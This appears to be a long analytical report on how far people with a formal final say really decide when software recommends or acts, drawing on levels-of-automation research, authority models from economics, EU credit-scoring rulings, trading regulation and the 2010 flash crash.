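In this procedure, the risk of a decision is the harm an error would cause multiplied by the probability of that error. Low-risk decisions are good candidates for high automation, because a person who had to make all of them might have no time for anything more important. High automation can also suit high-risk decisions when a person would have no time to respond. For example, if a nuclear reactor develops certain serious faults, the control rods drop into the core automatically.

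It is harder to decide how far to automate risky decisions when a person has time to make them. Parasuraman and colleagues think even full automation may be justified if nobody will ever have to take over from the machine, but they advise designers to keep decision automation moderate if a person may have to take over when it fails. An operator who has been watching a machine decide may not know what is happening when it stops, and may have forgotten how to do the job.

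Some evidence supports this advice. According to slides from NASA, more automation generally brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, though the problems are smaller if people can see what the automation is doing. In the pooled analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning examined, people had the most trouble resuming manual work where automation had gone beyond analysing information to selecting actions, but only six of the experiments involved that step. Jamieson and Skraaning also agree with another researcher's criticism that such models, which are based on human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

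Europe plans to automate air traffic control well beyond moderate levels. SESAR JU, the partnership that runs the EU's air traffic research, uses its own scale of 0 to 4 in its *A.3. Automation roadmap*. It expects European air traffic management to be at level 0 in 2030, level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045. At level 4, the system works by itself while a person supervises. If it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, it suggests going back to level 3 or lower, where the controller has more to do.

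This is the situation in which Parasuraman and colleagues recommended a moderate level of automation, because the controller would get more of the work back when the traffic was hardest to handle. SESAR JU plans to address the problem with training that maintains controllers' skills, new licensing schemes and early warning of declining performance. These measures might be enough, but under the 2000 paper's approach the designers would have to show that they are.

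The paper also advises that designers who do automate a risky decision to a high level should leave a person some part in carrying it out, so that someone has a last chance to notice a mistake. In the payments office, the software would choose the invoices and the clerk would type in the payments.

The clerk's typing is a good safeguard if she can recognise a strange payment and is allowed to refuse it, although experiments with wrong recommendations suggest that people often miss such mistakes. If her job is to copy the list, her typing only slows the payments. Both cases have the same profile, with a high level of automation for decisions and a low one for actions.

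A human step in the naval design may turn out to be even weaker. For safety-critical actions, the design offers a mode called "human-approved execution", in which the system acts after the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out. If she is dealing with another boat when the countdown ends, the action goes ahead without her approval. Her real safeguard is a veto window, the time she has to stop an action before the system carries it out.

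All this advice rests on how well people and machines perform. A designer who followed it could fully automate the choice of which suppliers to pay if the software made few costly errors and nobody had to take over. The suppliers might still want a person to decide, but Parasuraman and colleagues do not examine their wishes as a criterion.

### What a profile leaves out

Parasuraman and colleagues knew that their four stages were a gross simplification of how people think, but defended the division as useful in practice. In most tasks the stages overlap, and people go back and forth between looking and acting. A controller who doubts her plan, for example, may ask for another aircraft's altitude, gathering information while she decides. Others have found four stages too many, and the NASA slides reduce them to "what's going on" and "what do we do?". Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages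 & Levels, 20 Years After* that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the division could answer some of the doubts about its value to designers.

The main gap in a profile is that it doesn't identify anyone who holds power over the machine, such as the person who sets its objective. Adding more stages would not fill this gap. Schrills and Franke put objectives in a separate function, which they call the reference function. A route planner's objective, for example, might be a formula that weighs travel time against tolls and safety. They ask whether the machine's objectives contradict the user's, and suggest that a user who notices a conflict could adjust the algorithm.

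That is sensible if the user has the right to adjust it. A driver can often tell her route planner to avoid tolls. But if only the finance director may change the software's settings, the manager in the payments office can't stop it from minimising late fees, even if she recognises the conflict.

Someone also has to set how much the machine decides. At level 3 of the European roadmap, the controller chooses which aircraft the automation guides and can override the automation. In the naval design, someone chooses before the mission which actions need approval, and can lock the most critical ones so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. Parasuraman and colleagues discuss systems whose levels change with the situation, but a profile shows only the levels, not whether the operator, her employer or the machine itself can change them.

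*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software for running online services, goes further by rating authority separately. It classifies each system by the stage of work it handles, from detecting a fault to learning from it, and by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. Of the survey's 22 systems, all built on language models, 14 only advised people, six could also choose which data to look at next, and two could change the service itself.

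Separating the functions is useful because a program can be able to diagnose a fault without having permission to fix it. Role names can blur this difference. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) observes that an AI system assigned the role of critic may find a problem in an experiment but have no authority to stop the work. Zhao and colleagues instead rate what the software is permitted to do. At their highest level, "the human" defines the policy that the software follows. This person could be the engineer on duty or an executive.

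A profile doesn't show who is accountable either. Suppose two companies buy the same payments software and let it handle all four functions. At the first company, the manager chose the objective, can change it whenever she likes and answers to the auditor for the payments. At the second, head office chose the objective and only head office can change it, but the manager still answers to the auditor. Both systems have the profile of System B, but only the first manager has power over the payments she has to explain.

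## Does a person who keeps the final say still make the decision?

The manager who approved forty payments without opening an invoice had the final say over each one, but in effect the software chose them. How often this happens depends largely on how much the person with the final say knows. Aghion and Tirole modeled this mathematically for bosses and subordinates, and their model also gives a rough way to estimate how much real authority a recommendation system has.

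### When rubber-stamping makes sense

In the model, a boss and her subordinate choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. Each project would bring the boss some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as a better career. Some projects are so bad that neither would want to choose without knowing which is which. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

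The boss has formal authority. If she knows what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only he knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because on average it is good for her too and she could easily pick something worse. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − E) × e

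and in those cases he has real authority. The boss rubber-stamps his proposal, but this is a sensible choice given how little she knows.

Suppose an insurance company's software recommends whether to pay or refuse each of 600 claims an hour, and a reviewer has to approve every recommendation. She needs a minute to read a claim properly, so she can check 60 an hour. If she picks those 60 at random, E, the share she reads, is 60/600, or 0.1. The software always has a recommendation, so e is 1 and the software's real authority is (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. It effectively decides about 90 per cent of the claims, even though the reviewer approves all of them. To cut the software's share to half, the company would have to hire four more reviewers or send her only 120 claims an hour.

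She could instead spend six seconds on every claim. The company could then say that a person had looked at everything, but she might learn even less than before, because six seconds is barely enough to read the software's summary.

Checking at random is not the best use of her time either. If she reads the 60 largest claims and they make up half of the money, she decides where that half goes. That may satisfy the company, but it doesn't help someone with a small claim, which the software still decides. If the software also picks which 60 claims she reads, she will probably miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

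The model fits software imperfectly. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and proposes nothing, but the claims software may produce a recommendation even when its data are poor. Setting e to 1 means that the software always proposes something, however often it is wrong. A reviewer who accepts a proposal because they assume the software had good data may be making a mistake that the boss in the model never makes.

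Aghion and Tirole also examine what makes a boss more likely to rubber-stamp. One cause is having too many subordinates, which leaves her less time for each, so she loses control. They find that a company should still overload her to some extent, because subordinates who expect less interference put more effort into finding good projects. The claims software doesn't work harder when nobody is checking it, so a company that overloads its reviewer saves wages but gives up control without getting any extra initiative.

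Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the boss starts investigating only after the subordinate has made his proposal, so investigating delays the project. The sooner the project will become obsolete, the less she should investigate before accepting. If his interests are close enough to hers, she should accept at once. A designer who shortens a veto window can therefore increase a machine's real authority without changing anyone's formal rights.

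A veto also gives less control than a right of approval if using it is expensive. Aghion and Tirole compare a subordinate who needs permission to start a project with one who can start alone but whom the boss can stop later at a cost. This is roughly the difference between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. Suppose stopping a project costs the boss £10,000. She stops the subordinate's project if her favourite would bring in £50,000 more, but lets it continue if hers would bring in only £5,000 more, even though she knows she would have chosen differently.

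If a subordinate can prove that his project won't do real harm, a boss who knows too little can partly protect herself by refusing to approve anything without that proof. The insurance reviewer could likewise require the software to show a valid policy and a matching invoice for every claim it recommends paying. That would rule out some of the worst recommendations, but she still wouldn't know whether each of the others was the best choice.

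### Does the final say make people more careful?

The reviewer's E depends partly on how hard she tries, and she has more reason to try if her opinion can change the result. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a company that can give the final say to either its employee or its AI system.

The AI system identifies the company's best option with probability a. The employee finds out what the options are worth with probability h, which depends on her effort, and her preferred option may differ from the company's. Whichever of them has the final say decides if it has an answer. Otherwise, the other's recommendation goes ahead. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so she may be tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

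For example, let a be 0.8. Suppose the employee's own favourite option is worth 1 to her, the company's favourite is worth 0.5 to her, and her effort reduces her payoff by h²/2. She then chooses h = 0.6 if she has the final say and h = 0.2 if the AI has it.

| Who has the final say? | Employee's choice goes ahead | AI's choice goes ahead | Neither finds an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 60% | 32% | 8% |
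| AI system | 4% | 80% | 16% |

The final say therefore matters here, because it gives the employee a reason to find things out. It can also benefit the company. If her favourite is worth 90 per cent as much to the company as the company's own favourite, the company gets 0.86 of the best possible result when she has the final say and 0.84 when the AI has it. If her favourite is worth only half as much, the AI should have the final say, because the company then gets 0.82 with the AI deciding and 0.62 with her deciding.

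However, her authority shrinks as the AI improves because she has less reason to prepare to decide, especially if she has no strong preferences of her own. Suppose she likes the company's favourite option as much as her own. Even with the final say, she chooses h = 0.2 when the AI finds the answer 80 per cent of the time, and h = 0.05 when it finds the answer 95 per cent of the time.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may do better with a weaker AI than with a stronger one. In one of their examples, an employee who shares the company's interests always finds the best option when working without an AI. If the company adds an AI that finds the best option half the time and gives it the final say, the employee works half as hard, and together they find the best option only 75 per cent of the time. The company can even benefit from biasing the AI towards options the employee dislikes,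 because she then works harder to avoid them.

These results are theoretical, with no data on how people behave, and they assume that the employee weighs effort against reward fairly precisely. They also assume that effort is enough, but the insurance reviewer might care deeply about every claimant and still be unable to read 600 claims properly in an hour.

### When the recommendation is wrong

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people notice a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

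Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens cited an experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) in their paper on the four functions. In a simulated air-defence task, an imperfect aid gave some people information about an aircraft's status and gave others a recommendation. The two groups did equally well when the aid was right, but the group given recommendations did worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found something similar with commercial pilots dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Wrong information harmed the pilots' performance more when the display gave instructions than when it described the ice.

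One likely explanation is that someone given only information still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit. Someone given a recommendation can skip that step, so she is less likely to know when to reject the recommendation, even though she has the same right to choose.

The way a person gives approval may matter too. The 2000 paper also reported that people let more of a machine's errors through when they could accept its choice with a single button than when they had to enter it by hand. This is some support for having the clerk in the payments office type in the software's choice. But the extra typing slows her down, so she may have to hurry, which makes her less likely to notice a mistake.

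Some evidence suggests that carrying out the task is the important part. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, chose one and carried it out. While everything was working, people benefited most from automation of the last step. But when the automation failed, those who had not been carrying out the task themselves found it harder to recover.

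Automating the choice had milder effects. Performance improved only slightly, but people had less work and understood the situation better. Having the person and the computer generate options jointly produced poorer results than leaving it to either alone, which is evidence against the assumption that a shared decision combines the strengths of both.

When automation stops working, the person knows she has to act, but she may no longer be able to. A reviewer whose software wrongly recommends refusing a claim must first notice that there is a problem, because nothing has stopped working. Endsley and Kaber therefore provide better evidence about people's ability to take over than about the value of their approval.

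### Can anyone predict how well people will step in?

Designers want to know in advance how much a given level of automation will weaken a person's ability to step in. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general answer, the lumberjack effect. It holds that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps more while it works but does more harm when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. For instance, a surgeon with a more highly automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately when the aid is right, but have more trouble when it makes a mistake.

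Their main evidence is an analysis several of them published in 2014, which pooled 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance improved with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsened with every step. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, measured in 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to work manually, measured in nine.

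Six experiments crossed the boundary between analysis and decision, but only two of them measured manual recovery. The average for those two was −0.90. That is a reason to investigate the boundary further, but two experiments are too few to base a design on.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that few of these experiments used anyone but students. They also object that predictions of this kind need large amounts of data on human performance in conditions like those of the new design, and they quote a 1985 warning that such data did not exist and probably never would. They suspect that the concept of levels is itself flawed, in which case more experiments would not help.

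David Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley, takes a position in between. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that experiments on levels have produced conflicting results, but finds the levels useful and sees no better tool. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), he calls for more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level, including their workload and their performance when something goes wrong. In Kaber's summary, the refinements Wickens favours would have to explain why people's responses sometimes change abruptly from one level to the next. Sheridan is more doubtful. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

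Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The operators worked in a full simulator of a plant's control room. A computer system helped them run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, with three degrees of automation and a manual version for comparison. When a valve failed to close, operators with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others. They also did better on a questionnaire about which readings were important.

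Wickens and colleagues concede that their pooled analysis included few real operators in complex settings, but they don't accept the nuclear experiment as a proper test. Their best objection is that the valve failed while the computer system kept working. Help from a working system should make a broken valve easier to handle, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if the system had recommended the wrong step. They also point out that knowing which readings matter is different from knowing what those readings are. With only eight crews in each condition, they add, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

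An employer would want to know how often wrong recommendations mislead professionals, and these studies leave that unclear. The pooled analysis covers mostly students, and the nuclear experiment tested experts whose assistant made no mistakes. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with pilots is some evidence that wrong recommendations can mislead professionals too, but one experiment on icing can't establish how often an insurance reviewer or a nuclear operator would be misled. Wickens and colleagues reasonably call the effect's relevance to real workplaces an open question.

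Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how well reviewers catch a system's failures. Participants often see several failures in one session, and people tend to catch later failures more easily than the first. At work, a good system might fail once a year, so a reviewer might do worse than the experiments suggest. But experimenters often make failures random, whereas a reviewer with years of experience may know that the software struggles with, say, claims for water damage, and read those more carefully.

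Short experiments also miss the slow loss of skill, which Kaber describes in drivers. Drivers get less practice when the automation handles minor hazards, but they still have to take over for the difficult ones. If their skills decline faster than engineers can automate the response to difficult hazards, then for a time neither the driver nor the car will handle them well. A company that keeps a person to approve only the hardest cases may run into the same problem, because she no longer sees the easy cases she would have learned from.

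### What an override rate can show

Employers can easily count how often people reject a machine's recommendations. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Similarly, if a company trains its claims software on reviewers' past decisions, the software may stop recommending what they used to reject. The override rate would then fall even though the reviewers' judgement had shaped every recommendation.

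A low override rate can also have opposite causes. Suppose two reviewers each receive 600 recommendations an hour and reject three, or 0.5 per cent. The first checks 60 and disagrees with three, or 5 per cent of those she has read. The second handles simpler claims, checks all 600 and disagrees with three. Their records look identical, but E is 0.1 for the first reviewer and 1 for the second. The software decides most of the first reviewer's claims, while the second reviewer decides every claim herself and usually reaches the same result as the software.

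An employer could tell the two reviewers apart by secretly adding recommendations it knows are wrong. If it adds twenty, the first reviewer should catch about two and the second should catch them all, assuming they recognise every bad recommendation they read. In practice nobody catches everything, so the test usefully measures both how much a reviewer reads and whether she notices mistakes. The employer would have to cancel the planted decisions before they reached claimants.

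Some people also choose not to use their authority. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the case of a boss who knows she would prefer something else but lets a subordinate have his way on minor matters. She does this so that he and others will keep showing initiative, and she can take back control when something important comes up. An experienced reviewer may similarly let a recommendation through because correcting a £5 error isn't worth the delay. The reviewer has still made a decision, but it doesn't show up in an override rate.

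Aghion and Tirole mention other evidence that is harder to count but may be more revealing: whom the decisions benefit, and whom people in the organisation try to win over. If suppliers who want faster payment have stopped calling the manager and started studying how the software ranks invoices, they presumably think the ranking determines when they are paid.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

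Courts sometimes have to decide how much weight to give a person's final say. Aghion and Tirole noted that legal specialists increasingly wanted liability to reflect real authority. On that view, a parent company with few subsidiaries should be more liable for the harm they cause than one with many, because it can monitor each more closely.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related question in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

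The answer mattered because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them only in certain cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. If the decision was the lender's refusal and an employee had approved it, the restriction might not have applied to anyone. However, the German court that referred the case said a bank would almost always refuse a loan when a consumer's score was too low.

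The Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The score can therefore count as the decision even if a lender's employee has the formal right to approve the contract.

This places the decision earlier than the four-function model would. In that model, estimating the probability that someone will repay is information analysis, and the lender makes a separate choice when it sets the lowest score it will accept. A bank that lowered its minimum could approve thousands more loans without SCHUFA changing any scores. The bank therefore has considerable authority over its lending policy, but SCHUFA has real authority over which applicants fall below that minimum.

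The Court's reasons had as much to do with protecting people as with establishing who was in control. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made. Treating the score as a decision closes this gap.

It remains unclear what degree of reliance on the score "strongly" requires. A bank that follows the score in 99 per cent of cases may have read every application and agreed each time, or read none. The override rate is ambiguous in the same way. The Court didn't have to settle this, because the German court had described a practice in which a low score nearly always led to a refusal. A lender whose staff often approve people with low scores would have a better argument that it makes its own decisions.

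A later judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned what such a person is entitled to know. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The customer can use the explanation to contest the refusal, but the explanation doesn't give the operator's staff more knowledge or time when the next application arrives.

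## Who makes the decision in automated trading?

The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens opens with a securities analyst deciding on a large purchase, though most of its examples come from aviation. Software now does much of the work involved in such a purchase, and the European Union requires investment firms to report which person or program made the decision. Unlike the payments office, trading therefore has an official answer to the question of who decides, which can be compared with the taxonomies.

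### From signal to trade

Suppose a fund manager gets a signal from a news feed, which reports that a food company has warned of lower profits and its shares have dropped to £5. She reads the company's accounts, thinks other investors have overreacted and makes the investment decision to buy 200,000 shares. If she tried to buy them all at once, other traders would notice and raise their prices, so she gives the order to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones. She tells it to buy at a tenth of the market's pace, to pay no more than £5.10 a share and to stop when the market closes.

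If 30,000 shares changed hands in the past minute, the algorithm tries to buy 3,000 in the next. A router, a program that chooses the venue, sends 2,000 of them to one exchange and 1,000 to another. Each exchange's software then pairs the order with a seller's. By the close the algorithm has bought 180,000 shares at an average of £5.04. It did not buy the other 20,000 because the price was above her limit for part of the afternoon.

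The manager can fairly say that she decided to buy the shares, but she didn't decide to buy 180,000 of them or to pay £5.04. Those numbers resulted from her instructions, the algorithm's timing and the behaviour of everyone else in the market. A worse algorithm that paid £5.09 would have cost her clients another £9,000. Her choice to buy the shares matters more to them, because they lose £187,200 if the price falls to £4.

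### Coding a fund manager and a market maker

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell a share and earns the difference between its two prices. Suppose its system offers to buy the food company's shares at £4.99 and to sell them at £5.01. After several people sell to it, the system lowers both prices by a penny to attract buyers and deter more sellers. It may change its quotes hundreds of times an hour. The firm's staff chose which shares the system quotes, how many it may hold and how much it may lose before it shuts down.

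The table codes the manager's whole purchase, a single slice of it, and one of the market maker's quotes, on the assumption that staff at both firms see each order on a screen afterwards.

| | Manager's whole purchase | One slice of her order | One quote from the market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale, 1978 wording | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Ten-level scale, 2000 wording | No good fit | 7 | 7 |
| Information acquisition | Moderate | High | High |
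| Information analysis | Low | High | High |
| Decision selection | Low | High | High |
| Action implementation | High | High | High |

The coding of the whole purchase matches intuition, since the manager decides and the computer carries out her decision. The four-function profile shows this division well, but the 2000 list of levels can't show it. High automation throughout also seems right for the market maker, because nobody at the firm approves a quote before it goes out.

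More oddly, the taxonomies code a slice of the manager's order the same way as a market maker's quote. The slicing algorithm can only buy, and only one company's shares, up to a number and price the manager set. The market maker's system can buy or sell, and it can leave the firm with a large holding that no person chose. Neither taxonomy records this difference in how much people had decided before the programs started.

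Whoever does the coding must also choose which of the table's two columns applies to the manager. The algorithm is a tool for carrying out her decision if the whole purchase counts as one decision, but it makes hundreds of decisions to her one if each slice counts separately. Sheridan and Verplank's restriction to a single elementary decision doesn't help much when a decision can contain hundreds of smaller ones.

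The market maker's system is also hard to classify if it is allowed to stop quoting when prices jump. At level 10 of the 1978 scale, the system decides both whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. A system that can withdraw from the market but always informs the staff fits neither level 7 nor level 10.

Even a fully automatic market maker doesn't decide alone whether a trade takes place, because another party has to accept its offer. When the manager's algorithm accepts the offer at £5.01, two programs complete a trade that only one person wanted, and the market maker's staff may learn of it from a screen.

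### The names in a transaction report

Investment firms in the EU report their trades to regulators, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) specifies what the reports contain. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to execute it, including the venue, which other firm to send the order to, and any other conditions.

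If the manager's firm owns the slicing algorithm, its report would probably have her identifier in field 57 and the algorithm's code in field 59. The market maker's report would have an algorithm's code in both. Because field 57 records who or what made the original decision to buy the share, the reports can distinguish a slice from a quote, which the four-function model could not.

According to the regulation's recitals, whoever makes or executes an investment decision may be responsible for market abuse, such as price manipulation. An algorithm's identification code has to be unique to its program or trading strategy, and it stays the same whatever the program trades. If one program made suspicious trades in ten different shares, a regulator could use the code to find them all.

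The fields are less informative when a person and an algorithm share the work of execution, because Field 59 can record only one of them. The firm decides which is "primarily responsible", using criteria it set beforehand. Suppose two firms use the same algorithm in the same way, with a trader setting the price limit and the algorithm choosing the time and size of each slice. One firm reports the trader because its criteria give priority to setting the limit, while the other reports the algorithm because its criteria give priority to choosing the slices. Both could satisfy the wording of Article 9, and a regulator who counted the codes would conclude that the second firm was more automated.

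Article 8 has a similar rule for investment decisions made by several people, but none for those made jointly by a person and an algorithm. If software proposes a purchase and a trader approves it, the firm still has to identify either the trader or the software in field 57. The trader's identifier is poor evidence of real authority, because it would look the same whether she had studied the company for a month or approved forty proposals without reading them.

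Field 57 can also be empty. A firm fills it in only when it makes the decision on its own behalf or under a discretionary mandate, which is a client's permission to invest her money as the firm sees fit. If a client tells her broker to buy a particular share, the decision is hers and the broker leaves the field blank, whether she thought about it carefully or followed an app's recommendation.

There is another gap when a firm trades through someone else's algorithm. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2020), the EU's markets regulator, considered a case in which firm A executes a trade through an algorithm provided by firm B. In field 59, A must enter the person or algorithm on its own side that is primarily responsible for using B's algorithm, not B's algorithm itself. B enters its algorithm's identifying code in its own report, so a regulator can combine the two. But A's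 entry stays the same even if B is not an investment firm and has no duty to report, in which case no report would identify the algorithm that executed the trade.

Transaction reports also cover only trades that took place. If a program removes a company from the list a manager sees, or the manager rejects a program's proposal, there is no trade to report. Either decision can matter as much to the company as a purchase would. The two fields suit their purpose, which is to find out whom to question about a suspicious trade, but they would give a lopsided picture of who decides where a fund's money goes.

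### When does trading count as algorithmic?

The EU uses a separate classification to decide which trading needs special controls. MiFID II, its main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission.

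ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), which is non-binding, treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines even one parameter of an order. ESMA rejects the argument that trading isn't algorithmic when a trader has to authorise the orders before they go out, since an algorithm still determined part of the order.

The definition excludes a tool that only informs a trader of an opportunity, provided that execution isn't algorithmic. It also excludes a router that only chooses the venue. It does cover a system that automatically splits a large order into smaller ones.

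| Arrangement | Is it algorithmic trading? | Who mainly chooses what to trade? |
|---|---|---|
| A person settles the whole order and a simple router picks the venue | No | The person |
| Software suggests a share, and a trader always buys it but sets the amount, price and time by hand | No | The software |
| A manager picks a share and an algorithm slices her order | Yes | The manager |
| Software writes the whole order and a trader approves it | Yes | It depends on how well she checks |
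| A market maker's system sets its own quotes | Yes | The system, within limits set by staff |

The definition therefore doesn't measure decision authority. It can exclude a trader who buys whatever her software suggests, but it covers a manager who spends a month choosing one stock if she then lets a program split her order into smaller ones.

It makes sense for the rules to treat a right of approval and a veto (levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale) alike, because the rules are about the danger of bad orders. According to ESMA, the risk lies in the parameters that an algorithm sets, any of which may endanger orderly trading. An order with a misplaced decimal point can disrupt a market whether or not a person approved it.

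The definition also doesn't quite match the transaction report. Choosing a venue counts as part of execution for field 59 but does not, by itself, make trading algorithmic. A simple router's code could therefore appear in field 59 for a trade that MiFID II doesn't class as algorithmic, and anyone using that field to count algorithmic trades would wrongly include it.

Firms that trade algorithmically have to test their programs and install controls on the orders they send. ESMA examined these controls after prices crashed briefly in the Nordic markets in 2022. It found that most firms had controls, but that firms set and managed them in different ways, which were not always robust.

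Some of the controls also redistribute authority among people. A "hard block" stops any order beyond a certain price, value or volume. A trader can't override it on her own, and changing the limit involves the firm's risk-management and compliance staff. Like the equipment Fitts and colleagues wanted for air traffic controllers, it gives power to whoever sets the rule. A "soft block" only warns her that she is near a limit, and she can dismiss the warning. ESMA recommends making her take an active step first, such as re-entering the order details, presumably so that she doesn't dismiss warnings out of habit.

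The limits on value and volume have to apply to a sliced order as a whole as well as to each slice. Otherwise, an algorithm stuck in a loop could send a thousand orders, each small enough to pass. Applying the limits at both levels handles slicing better than either column of the earlier table does, because it accounts for both the manager's one decision and the hundreds made by the algorithm.

A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, according to ESMA, and no contract can transfer that accountability. The firm should also be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. This gives it at least a veto, though it may still have little say over how the algorithm sets prices.

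### The sale of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated this "flash crash" and released their findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). According to their summary, quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the major indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 per cent, then rebounded almost as quickly. Many individual shares fell by 5, 10 or even 15 per cent.

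According to an excerpt from the findings on TraderPlanet, a website for traders, the sale at the centre of the investigation began at 2:32 p.m. A mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in the value of shares it already held. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

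If V is the number of contracts that everyone traded in the past minute, the algorithm's target for the next minute is

0.09 × V

When the trading volume V is 10,000, the algorithm tries to sell 900 contracts, and when V is 50,000, it tries to sell 4,500. The rule works well if heavy trading means many people want to buy. But V also rises when nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the algorithm then sells faster even though there are no new buyers.

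Posner, relying on the New York Times, writes in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* that a sale of this size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes. The company therefore sold an average of 3,750 contracts a minute, rather than the 250 a minute of a five-hour sale. If the algorithm kept to its target, the whole market was trading about 42,000 contracts a minute.

A person chose both to sell and how to sell. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists the alternatives: the trader could have sold the contracts as one block, handed the order to a broker or managed the sale personally. In the four-function model, the sale has the same coding as the fund manager's purchase, with low automation of the decision and high automation of the action. This coding is accurate, but it treats the sale's most important feature, its speed, as part of carrying out a decision.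 A clerk who types in payments faster doesn't change who gets paid or how much, but an algorithm that sells $4.1 billion of futures faster can change the price for everyone else, so the choice of pace should count as a separate decision.

It is harder to say who decided how fast to sell. The algorithm only multiplied a number by 0.09 to calculate how much to sell each minute. Other traders supplied that number without knowing that it affected the speed of the sale. The trader who chose the rule had the authority to control the speed, because they could have added a minimum price or a minimum duration. But the rule contained no duration, and the trader may not have expected the sale to finish so soon.

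The trader probably decided the pace by choosing the rule, without knowing what the pace would be. The finance director was in the same position after choosing the payments software's objective. A taxonomy based only on who acts at each moment will attribute the result to the program, and one based only on the original order will omit the result.

Someone at the company could presumably have halted the algorithm during the sale, but they would have had at most 20 minutes to use that veto, while the algorithm sold an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. They would also have had to work out whether the algorithm was driving the price down or merely selling while it fell.

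The sale's role in the crash was disputed afterwards. Posner names the seller as Waddell & Reed. In a statement during the investigation, quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said it believed that about 250 firms had been trading E-Minis during the sell-off and that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily. It added that the price had rallied during its sale. The regulators, without judging any firm, had noted that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders between 2:30 and 2:45 p.m. According to WatersTechnology's summary, their final report concluded that the sale triggered the crash. If Waddell & Reed was right, the pace of the sale did less harm than the regulators thought, but the trader and the algorithm still divided the decision in the same way.

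The controls that EU firms must now have might not have prevented such a sale. A cap on the value of an order is meant to catch mistakes, and this seller intended to sell $4.1 billion of contracts. A price limit could have stopped the algorithm, but only if the firm measured it from a fixed starting point, because a limit that follows the market price falls with it.

### How much trading do algorithms decide?

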